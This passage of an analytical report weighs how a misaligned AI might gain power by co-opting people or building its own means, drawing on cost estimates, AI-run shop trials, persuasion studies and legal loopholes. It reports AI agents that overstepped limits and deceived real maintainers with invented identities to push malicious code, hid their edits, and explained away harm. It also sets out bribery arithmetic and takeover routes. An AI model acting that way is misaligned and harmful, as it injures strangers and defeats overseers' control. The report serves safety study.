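Many attempts might therefore fail. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites a judgement from February's *International AI Safety Report* that current systems could not make humanity lose control. They would need to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. AI has improved quickly since February, so the judgement is a poor guide to the strongest models at the end of the year. Axios also notes recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own.

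An AI that could judge its chances well would not usually make a hopeless attempt. In Carlsmith's terms, failed attempts would come mostly from AIs that overestimated themselves or had little to lose. People would get a warning from these failures, but the AIs that failed would tend to be less capable, or more desperate, than those still cooperating.

### How bargaining affects the choice of route

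An AI could use honest trade either to work through human institutions or to build its own means. If it earned a fortune legally, it could hire people, buy robots, or both. A factory owner who sold it the robots would see an ordinary customer. So even if an AI would rather trade than fight, it might not keep depending on people.

An AI's training could affect its choice as much as the resources each option requires. Suppose developers gave an AI a strong aversion to violence but a much weaker one to flattery. Carlsmith's reasoning implies that it would lean towards winning people over, even if using robots offered a slightly better chance of success. An AI that strictly avoided deceiving anyone might prefer to buy equipment openly. Neither the trade argument nor RAND's study covers which aversions a misaligned AI would have.

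The bargain is least stable when the AI is close to producing what it needs itself, because it will soon stop needing what people make. An AI could keep every agreement for years while spending its profits on robots to replace the people it trades with. People bargaining with it would need to watch what it bought as well as whether it kept its agreements.

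## What each route costs, and how long AI needs human labour

For small jobs, an AI would spend less by using the data centres, chip factories and power plants people have already built than by building its own. This saving is the usual argument for co-option, but it is much less clear for an AI that wants control of a site, because control is expensive and owners often won't sell it.

### The price of one data centre

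Suppose an AI wants lasting use of a data centre that draws one gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that such a site costs $50 billion to $60 billion, about $35 billion of it for Nvidia's products. Building one takes around two years. The developer Crusoe started work on a 1.2-gigawatt campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, in June 2024 and planned to finish in mid-2026.

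The people who run such a site cost very little by comparison. Estimates of the permanent staff range from about a hundred to more than a thousand. At $150,000 a year each, 1,000 staff would cost $150 million a year, and $50 billion would pay them for 333 years.

Paying the technicians doesn't give an AI the use of the machines, so co-option is less cheap than this makes it look. The AI would also have to rent the machines, at a price that covers the owner's investment. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to pay Oracle about $300 billion over roughly five years for 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. That is about $13 billion per gigawatt each year, so four years of rent would cost about as much as construction. Renting is cheap mainly for a customer who needs little. An AI can pay for one hour on one machine or one visit from an Equinix technician, but it would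 need a whole chip factory to make even a few chips of its own.

A tenant also has no say over whether the site stays open. To get that say honestly, the AI would have to buy the company that owns the site. In October 2025, a group of investors that included Nvidia and BlackRock agreed to pay about $40 billion for Aligned Data Centers, which had about five gigawatts of capacity, much of it still planned. Even a buyer with enough money can be refused. That same month, shareholders of Core Scientific, another operator, voted down a takeover by CoreWeave that had been worth about $9 billion when it was announced.

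Winning over the people in charge would cost much less. Giving 50 managers and engineers $1 million each would cost $50 million, a thousandth of the price of building. The main drawback is the risk that one of them talks. If each has a 2% chance of reporting the scheme, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With five people it is about 10%. These figures are invented, and colleagues who talk to each other don't decide independently, but the example shows why buying a service has an advantage besides its low price, since a technician who replaces a disk has no secret to report.

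### A chip factory takes longer

A chip factory involves similar sums but takes longer to start production. When the US Commerce Department announced support for TSMC's Arizona site in 2024, the plan was for three factories costing more than $65 billion and employing about 6,000 people. That is about $21.7 billion and 2,000 people per factory. At the same assumed $150,000 each, wages would be $300 million a year, so the cost of building the factory would cover about 72 years of wages. TSMC began building the first factory in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024.

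For an AI that its developer might replace, those years may matter more than the money. At the 30% yearly risk of replacement used earlier, it would have about a one-in-four chance of lasting four years. Even if it lasted, it would still depend on other companies, because only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require.

Building a factory also takes more people than running it. The Commerce Department expected the Arizona project to create over 20,000 construction jobs, more than three times the permanent staff. Until robots can do construction work, an AI that wants its own factory has to start by hiring thousands of people, or by paying companies that do. In the early years, the second route therefore involves more human labour than the first, and the AI becomes independent only at the end, if at all.

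### What an AI can buy from people today

Software could order human labour long before people worried about AI agents doing so. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which closed on 30 September 2026, let programs send small online tasks to a large pool of workers. The newer idea is to sell physical errands the same way.

RentAHuman launched in February 2026 as a site where AI agents could hire people to collect packages, inspect shops or attend events. The client sets a price and says what proof it wants, and the site holds the money until the client approves the work. An agent can search for and hire people through a software connection. Semafor described an agent that, while helping to run a convention, noticed the beer was low and paid somebody to deliver more.

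Many people are willing to do this work. The site claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks and had more than 787,000 profiles by December. It has far fewer jobs than it first appeared to have. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected every public listing on one day in February and found 303, while the homepage advertised 12,049. The larger number matched the total number of places, since one listing could seek 500 people for the same task. The median pay was $25 per worker.

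Clients had marked 37 of those 303 listings as completed, but 35 of the 37 showed no place filled, so very few jobs may have been finished. RentAHuman does not publish a total. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page, as a listing asked, and submitted proof, but the client never accepted the application or paid. A reporter also earned nothing in two days on the site, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

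By the autumn RentAHuman had more profiles but not clearly more business. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, called its success "symbolic for now". He found an artist who had paid someone $70 to stand in Budapest for two hours holding a sign saying that an AI had hired them, and an unexplained job in Porto that paid €9 for walking in circles outside the city hall. The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told him that most listings came from people who run or use agents. Parolari (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo*, reports that the site's instructions allow for a person to approve the payments.

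*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) provides the best count of who is hiring. It covers 779 task listings from late May. Site labels attributed 676 to humans and 72 to agents or bots. Fewer than half of the listings required anything physical, and clients had already cancelled 404 of the 779. Two rival sites had one listing in total.

Those labels are unreliable, however. In February, Mehta and Deshkumar found that the site labelled nearly all of their 303 listings as human, although 99 had arrived through software connections. An agent's listing can therefore be labelled as a person's. A person can also post through software, so neither count shows how often an AI decided to hire someone.

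In YeckehZaare's data, 75% of agent-labelled listings were for physical action, compared with 45% of human-labelled ones. This is what we would expect if agents mainly need people for physical work, but the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, and 30 of the listings were for field research. YeckehZaare treats the pattern as a hypothesis to test.

RentAHuman shows that an AI with a payment card can hire a stranger for a harmless ten-minute job for about the price of lunch. It gives no evidence that an AI could assemble a workforce this way. RentAHuman's most visible jobs have been one-off stunts, whereas keeping a data centre running takes people who know the facility and return regularly.

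### AI managers and the people behind them

Running a business is a harder test, because the AI has to earn the money it spends. In an experiment published in November 2026, the mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis gave an agent called Cass about two weeks and access to email, social media accounts and a payment card. According to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026), Cass designed a mug with a programming joke on it and opened an online shop without being told how. Fry's team then said they would erase Cass if it sold nothing by 9 a.m. Cass wrote to a newspaper's technology editor and to the Science Museum in London, but sold nothing.

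Cass also ran up more than $100 in AI usage costs trying to buy 50 paperclips, and failed because it could not get past checks designed to keep out bots. Fry, posing as a stranger, talked it into publishing its passwords. An AI that planned to support itself by running a business would have to defend its accounts against professional scammers.

Shops with more human support have done better. In 2025, Anthropic put its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called *Project Vend*. Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, built the equipment and stocked the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the AI into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost.

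In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) that December, the company used newer models, gave the AI records of what it had paid for its stock, and made it look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss mostly disappeared, but the sums were small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) put total sales from seven vending machines at just over $14,000, before costs.

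People were still involved in nearly all the physical work and some of the decisions. The AI had no direct way to pay, so a person checked every purchase. It nearly agreed to a contract for future onions before an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. It also tried to hire a member of staff as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to employ anyone.

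A few months later, Andon Labs gave an AI that authority. The company signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card. Rent comes to $90,000 a year, close to Luna's starting budget. The agent advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handled stock, prices and suppliers while people greeted customers and filled the shelves. A post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, says the agent makes most daily decisions alone and asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear.

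Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, explains that Luna's employees legally work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. This protects them from the agent's mistakes, which have been serious. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, lists false statements about the shop, surveillance of the staff and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan. Because of the guarantee, the trial also can't show whether people would work for an AI with no company behind it.

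Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by an AI agent called Mona, passed a Swedish labour inspection, but its human staff had to catch Mona's errors. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. Mona made other odd purchases too, and the baristas started a shelf for the strangest ones.

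Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg that people could hardly run the vending machines better than AI does now. He guessed that AI would replace people in two years at a company like Walmart and in five years in health care. He sells the idea, but the order is plausible, given his view that regulation and physical surprises hold AI back more than a lack of intelligence does. When about 25 journalists gave another of his agents dozens of requests at once, it recorded purchases it hadn't made and ordered everything the night before the event.

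In each trial, the AI did best at ordering, pricing and scheduling, while people did the physical work, applied common sense about kitchens and took legal responsibility. A stronger model might soon fix the problem with the eggs, but it would still need people for physical work such as making coffee.

### Could an AI live on what it earned?

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024), by Josh Clymer and colleagues, examines a more threatening kind of self-support, in which an AI gets a copy of itself outside its developer's control, makes money, buys computing power with it and runs more copies. Clymer and colleagues found no decisive barrier to a sufficiently capable AI doing this on a large scale.

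Their revenue estimate relied on crime. They assumed that such AIs could take 5% of the market for business email fraud, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to get a payment, and calculated that this would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. To reach 5%, the AIs would have to succeed against banks and victims trying to stop them, and human criminals using AI would have to leave that much of the market free.

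Suppose the AIs made $300 million a year. They could hire 2,000 people at $150,000 each, or rent about 2% of a one-gigawatt data centre. Saving up to buy the whole data centre would take them more than 160 years. Their income would be enough to work through people but far too little to replace them. To replace people, the AIs would have to earn much more or persuade someone else to pay for the factories, as the AI does in AI 2027.

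METR asked whether AIs could keep buying computing power from an economy that people run. The self-sufficiency that Cotra and Lee debated in 2026 is much harder to achieve, because the AIs would have to do without that economy. An AI could meet METR's standard decades before it became self-sufficient, and during that time it would be out of its developer's control but still dependent on power companies, chip makers and landlords.

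### What an AI can own or sign

American and European law treat an AI system as a tool or property, but it can still make binding agreements for someone else. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The parties to the contract are the people or companies using the software. When Luna orders candles, Andon Labs owns them and owes the payment.

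An AI can also run a company without owning it. Eisenpress (2024), in *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, noted that one company had already named an AI as its chief executive. But the role carries less power than it seems to, because Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are registered, requires every director of a corporation to be human, and the directors can dismiss the chief executive.

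The legal scholar Shawn Bayern proposed a way around this in the mid-2010s. American law is more flexible about limited liability companies, which have members instead of shareholders and let them write most of the rules. A person would set up such a company with an operating agreement that committed it to do whatever a piece of software decided. The person would then withdraw, leaving the company with no members. The software still wouldn't be a legal person, but the company it directed would be, and could own property, sign contracts and sue.

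The obvious obstacle is the model law many states follow, which requires a company to dissolve after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule. Another legal scholar, Matthew Scherer, rejected his reading of the law and doubted that courts would accept the result. Lynn LoPucki took the idea seriously and warned that criminals would find such companies useful, and that states competing for registration fees might be slow to ban them.

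Even if Bayern is right, the benefit to an AI would be modest. The company would still need a registered agent to receive legal papers. It would also need a bank account, and banks usually want the name of a person who controls the company. A court could freeze its assets, and it would have no human owner to defend them. It would be simpler for the AI to use a person willing to sign whatever it gives them, who could also meet inspectors face to face.

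Lawmakers have mostly moved away from giving AI a legal status of its own. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that could be liable for damage. The next year, more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the Commission did not propose it. Idaho passed a law against recognising AI as a legal person in 2022, and Utah did the same in 2024.

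Scholars have continued the debate for other reasons. Salib and Goldstein, for example, want to give AIs property and contract rights so that the AIs have more reason to trade than to fight. The Future of Life Institute, which published Eisenpress's essay, returned to the subject in June 2026 with *Should AIs be people too?*, which uses the Dutch East India Company as its example of an early corporate person.

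Such rights would make both routes easier. An AI could pay staff directly, and it could buy a robot factory without putting it in somebody else's name. Under present law, the factory would legally belong to a person or company, who could sell it. An AI building its own means would therefore have to start by co-opting at least the legal owner, unless it could keep the factory hidden or defend it by force.

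### When robots become the cheaper choice

For a company, a robot is worth buying when the wages it saves exceed what it costs to own. If w is the yearly cost of a worker, f the share of the job the robot can do, P its price, L the number of years it lasts and m its yearly upkeep, the condition is

f × w > P/L + m.

A $100,000 humanoid robot with $10,000 a year in upkeep costs $30,000 a year if it lasts five years. Replacing a $50,000-a-year worker with it then saves money once it can do more than 60% of the job. If the robot wears out after a year, it costs $110,000, and replacing the worker loses money however skilled the robot is. This is why Lee stresses durability and repairs as well as hands.

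He also points out that the qualities can make up for one another. Cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned machines for them, for example with bigger knobs. So a fast rise in the number of mediocre robots would persuade him that he had been too sceptical.

A misaligned AI would have a further reason to buy robots, since a robot it controls can't refuse or report an order. But it would get little of that benefit from a robot that does 99% of a job, because the person who does the last 1% can still stop the work. The AI would gradually save more on wages as robots improved, but it wouldn't be independent of human workers until it needed none of them.

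Lee thinks an AI could technically direct a whole society of workers through earpieces a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He hopes nobody would put up with it. If he is right about the gap, an AI seeking power in those years would have to rely on people. Cotra leaves open the possibility that a superintelligence would not have to wait for such robots, because it might first develop small self-copying machines in human laboratories.

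Several measurements would show whether AI was coming to rely less on human labour. Cotra wants graphs of how well robotic hands work and how fast companies are making humanoids. Lee would add the price of humanoids and how easy they are to repair. He would take a world full of specialised robots but few humanoids as a sign that people remain essential. Cotra would count any kind of automation that took over more of the work as a sign that AI needed people less.

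They both need to know how many people it takes to keep AI running. Cotra would like someone to record what people do and what machines do at each step of the whole supply chain, including TSMC's factories and the power plants. Repeating the count every year would show how fast the total was falling from the tens of millions she guesses it takes now. It would also settle part of their disagreement, because the total falls by the same amount whether a humanoid robot or a machine bolted to the floor replaces a worker.

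In *Import AI 462*, Clark sees progress towards self-sustaining AI as a measure of how much bargaining power people are losing. That is right for humanity as a whole, but the individual workers AI still needs may gain power. If 1,000 technicians could keep everything going, each would have far more power to stop it than a technician has today, though so small a group would also be easier to win over or coerce.

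## Whether AI systems can and do get people to act for them

An AI with a payment card can already hire a stranger for a small errand. A misaligned AI would also need people to do things it couldn't openly advertise, such as approving a suspicious budget or skipping a safety check, so it would have to persuade or deceive them. Researchers have run large experiments on how well AI systems persuade people when told to. The best evidence on whether they manipulate people unprompted comes from security tests in 2026, in which some agents targeted real people.

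### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI and human persuaders, with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 text conversations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, took part in the study. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

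The human side was strong. It included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and each prepared for about eight hours. It also included 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations for various causes. The best in each group could win £1,000.

The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. The difference was 8.3 points for the debaters, 7.2 for the tournament winners, 6.9 for the canvassers and 4.7 for a group of 132 ordinary online workers. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. None of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two experiments reliably beat the AI average.

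Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This raised their score to 9.7 points, an improvement that could be due to chance. Limiting the AI to human length and speed did more to close the gap. It had been writing replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. With the limits, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its conversations contained about 12 checkable factual claims instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims was a good predictor of how much opinions moved, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

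An AI that wanted to pass as a person would therefore have to slow down and lose its advantage over a good human persuader, because a colleague who answered every message at once with 300 words would soon seem odd. An AI adviser that everybody knows to be an AI can reply that way without arousing suspicion, which gives a misaligned AI one more reason to influence people from a job they have given it.

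The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control, about three times the canvassers' increase of just under 7 pence. Participants gave away real money, but the sums were small and the researchers had supplied them.

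### What lasts outside the experiment

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on those who replied had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared. An AI that needed lasting supporters would therefore have to keep talking to them.

Many people talk to the same chatbot every week, so an AI might persuade them gradually, without any single conversation having a large effect. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the persuasive effect or increase it.

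*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* relies on gradual change of this kind. But a covert persuader has to wait for an opening and can't push harder without giving itself away. A lasting shift of about two points across a large part of the electorate could let an AI decide a close election, but it would be far too small to create the devoted followers the essay describes, unless the effect kept growing for years or the AI found people who were much easier to influence.

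An AI might gain more influence through attachment than through argument. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) summarises AISI studies with nearly 100,000 participants. It reports persuasive effects of 12 to 16 percentage points for leading models and says that AI systems are better than people at deception. In studies that followed people over time, some came to seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. People became most attached to AI that expressed only moderate interest in a relationship. Someone attached to a chatbot will keep coming back to it, so it can renew persuasive effects that would otherwise fade, but wanting to talk to an AI is very different from being willing to take risks for it.

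In an earlier study, UK AISI tested how well 19 models could persuade people on more than 700 political issues, with over 76,000 participants. Training a model to persuade and giving it the right instructions increased its persuasiveness more than tailoring its arguments to each person did, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A developer that trained a model to win people's approval could therefore make it very persuasive by accident.

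Most of this evidence fits Linch's estimate that AI is much less persuasive in real settings than in the laboratory. Participants in experiments are paid to stay in the conversation. In real settings, people ignore messages from strangers, and platforms try to keep bots out. Human campaigners also have trouble persuading people. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that contact from campaigns had, on average, no effect on how Americans voted in general elections.

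The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* suggests that the main risk may come from the scale, speed and coordination of AI messages, more than from how persuasive each one is. Sending more messages achieves little if people delete them unread. But hundreds of millions of people already start conversations with chatbots, so an AI that worked through a popular product would already have the attention that campaigners struggle to get.

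### Moving an organisation

An organisation rarely acts because one person has changed their mind. Suppose a purchase needs signatures from five officials who all start out opposed. A human persuader who won over each official 34% of the time would get all five signatures less than 0.5% of the time. An AI with the 48% success rate from the policy experiments would get them more than five times as often, but still only about 2.5% of the time (0.48⁵).

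The real odds could be better or worse. Unlike people taking a survey, officials have to answer for what they sign, but they may also feel safer signing once others have. The calculation mainly suggests that an AI should look for one person who can decide alone or excuse others from the usual checks. In Kastner's scenario, the AI gets most of its influence this way, through a chief executive.

In a 2011 model of dictators and their viziers, the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin showed why a weak ruler may prefer a mediocre vizier. A competent one is better at judging when a plot against the ruler will succeed, which makes him more dangerous to employ. A leader who doubted an AI's loyalty would have the same reason to choose a less capable model. But a leader who thinks of the AI as office software may never ask whether it is loyal, and one who chooses a weaker model might lose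 to a rival with a better one.

An AI could also get people to do things without changing their opinions. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran covert political campaigns on social media, used one Facebook page to call a protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston and another to call a counter-protest at the same place and time. People turned up to both. The agency also paid for free self-defence classes aimed at black Americans, and the trainers did not know who was funding them. In this report's terms, the trainers and protesters were unknowing helpers.

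Yet the agency seems to have persuaded hardly anyone. Gregory Eady and colleagues compared Americans' survey answers before the 2016 election with what the respondents had seen on Twitter, and found no meaningful relationship between seeing the agency's posts and changes in attitudes or voting. The people in Houston already held their opinions, and the agency gave them an occasion to act. An AI could likewise look for people who already wanted something useful to it.

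This is probably easier than persuasion, but it has limits. The agency could get protesters onto a pavement for an afternoon, but it couldn't control what they did afterwards, and the protest gave it no say over Houston's budget or police. To get that kind of control, an AI would need people with authority to keep acting for it, and none of these experiments or campaigns tested whether they would.

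### The July 2026 incident

Researchers told the AI systems in the persuasion experiments to persuade people, but in July 2026, AI agents tried to manipulate real people without being asked.

AISI was testing how well several models could break into a simulated computer network and find a protected piece of data. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers from one of the test systems. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, meaning software whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. They stopped all the runs within about an hour.

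According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models attempted the exercise 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions towards real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst case, the agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. It then invented several people and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. When someone questioned the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also contacted other people directly and tried to get them to run malicious code. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts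 and materials it had left.

The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment built for that purpose. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm but judged that several cases had come close to it and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert. The agent had tried to get people to help it unknowingly, and it failed at the point where one of them had to agree. However, maintainers check strangers' code as part of their job, so a busy office worker might have been easier to fool.

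AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the public could not have used the models in this form. It said there was no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, but there has been at least one milder case. Anthropic describes how a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected a change proposed by an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

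### What caused it

AISI's first explanation was that the agents were trying to finish the exercise. The exercise was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told them to avoid real people, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models with safety training. AISI could not yet say whether the agents knew that the people were real.

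In its first public response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic said the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about testing capable agents safely, but did not name a cause.

To investigate what Mythos 5 had understood, AISI recreated the situation just before the agent submitted its code, this time with a simulated internet (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The researchers edited the agent's summary of its own work to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 trials. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person and break the rules.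 When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still went ahead in three of 25 trials.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model tended to reach whatever conclusion let it continue the task. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was fictional. Mythos 5 often pointed out that he used AI coding tools, as many real programmers do. It sometimes reasoned that a responsible exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the stranger had to be part of the exercise. In 12% of its answers, it took the date, 2026, as a sign that its environment was fake, although Anthropic released the model in June 2026. All of these arguments supported continuing, and Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

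Anthropic reached a similar diagnosis of four other incidents, in which its models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. It first said the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated, but later withdrew that explanation and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. It reported no evidence that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. These findings did not cover AISI's incident and only partly apply to it, because the agent in AISI's test had tried to make its actions look harmless and other agents had shared accounts.

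AISI and Anthropic differ on where the bad reasoning comes from. AISI, which had little information about the training, suspects that it rewarded models for finishing tasks even when they had explained away the evidence. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training records, but it did not become more frequent as training went on, which counts against a simple version of that theory. Anthropic could examine the training but has an obvious interest in the answer, and it could not identify a single root cause either. It has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents independently.

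One of Anthropic's incidents also suggests that people can be harder targets than computer systems. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it without the model having to persuade anyone to approve it. In AISI's test, the agent had to go through a person to reach its victims, and that person refused.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI wanted to know whether other models would behave the same way. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) built 100 fictional cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Another AI model simulated the internet and everyone on it, so no real person was at risk. As in July, the researchers switched off the safeguards that would normally block attacks.

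GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, two earlier OpenAI models. Astra created false identities to deceive the simulated maintainers and to argue against accurate security warnings. It sometimes offered useful contributions before a harmful one, as the human attacker did in the XZ Utils case. Many runs ended early because Astra could not get past simulated checks against bots, so AISI thinks longer tests would have given higher figures.

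Astra often asked for permission first, which the two earlier models never did. Asking is a good sign only if a person answers. In the ten exercises where Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, it asked in 82% of runs and always got the same automatic reply, which told it to use its best judgement. It treated that reply as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that no human had written it.

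Souly and colleagues clarified the instructions by adding one sentence saying that anything not listed as allowed was off limits. In the same ten exercises, the most serious behaviour fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

The main caveat is that Astra may have known that none of it was real. It often discussed whether parts of the environment were simulated, sometimes gave this as its reason for attacking, and spotted some of the simulator's mistakes. In a later round of tests, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Astra said in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. If Astra believed the people it attacked were fictional, it still broke the rules of the exercise, but its attacks don't show that it would hurt real people.

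Souly and colleagues remain concerned, partly because Astra also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. Some of its evidence for a simulation was also wrong, as when it called a 64-character code fake because it had counted 63 characters. The Mythos 5 case gives reason to suspect that a model's belief that it is in a simulation is sometimes an excuse. But Astra was in a simulation, while Mythos 5 in July wrongly believed it was in one, so Astra's 29% is a poor estimate of how often it would attack real people.

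The simulations are an even poorer guide to whether it would succeed, because an AI played the maintainers. How readily an AI accepts a false identity is weak evidence of how readily a person would.

The later tests covered eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and Astra in 32%, while Anthropic's newer Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 did so in 1% or less. The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. AISI therefore could not tell whether Anthropic had made its models safer or only better at recognising tests.

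### Using people for a task and seeking power

In all of these tests, the agents used real or simulated people to complete an assigned exercise. That is a serious fault, but it differs from pursuing long-term power. An agent that sought power would have reason to keep its accounts and contacts after the exercise ended, and to collect more during tasks that did not need them. Neither AISI nor Anthropic reports anything like that. The closest case is the agent that left accounts behind for others, but the agents that used them were working on the same exercise.

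Astra's response to one added sentence also fits a task gone wrong better than a secret plan. A patient AI hiding long-term goals would have little reason to attack strangers over a practice exercise, since that could get it retrained. Similarly, in the shutdown experiments described earlier, clear instructions removed most of the resistance from some models. None of this rules out hidden goals, because the investigators relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, and models don't write down everything that affects what they do.

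The tests are weak evidence about whether an AI would rather work through people or build its own means. The agents had only a computer and an internet connection, so they could not have built anything physical. Many turned to outside people only after their technical attempts had failed, and one of Astra's justifications was that no other route remained. People therefore seem to have been a fallback for these agents. The agents also treated deceiving a stranger as an ordinary way to solve a problem, without anyone suggesting it.

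The difference between a task and a bid for power is less reassuring when the task is long. The exercises lasted hours or days, but a company might tell an agent to keep a data centre profitable for ten years. Friendly officials, dependent suppliers and a weak oversight team would be useful to that agent the whole time. If it were as ready to explain away harm as Mythos 5 was in July, it could end up doing much of what the first view predicts while pursuing only the goal its owner had given it.

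## What past cases of capture show

No AI system is known to have spent years winning over officials and suppliers, so evidence about how such a campaign might go has to come from human cases. Small groups have often gained control of much larger institutions, and others have tried and failed. The useful questions about each case are what the newcomers started with, whose cooperation they needed, how long they took, what exposed them and whether anyone could have reversed the result.

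### Cortés and his allies

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three similar conquests to argue that a small AI could take over the world without godlike technology. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in August 1521. Francisco Pizarro began his conquest of the Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against enemies with more cannons.

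Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and full training would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the conquistadors also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests, while the people they attacked had never met anyone like them. He imagines a war between ordinary people and people with AI advisers. The side with advisers wins, and by the end the advisers rule through the humans who obey them. Shulman later used the same history in his own scenario.

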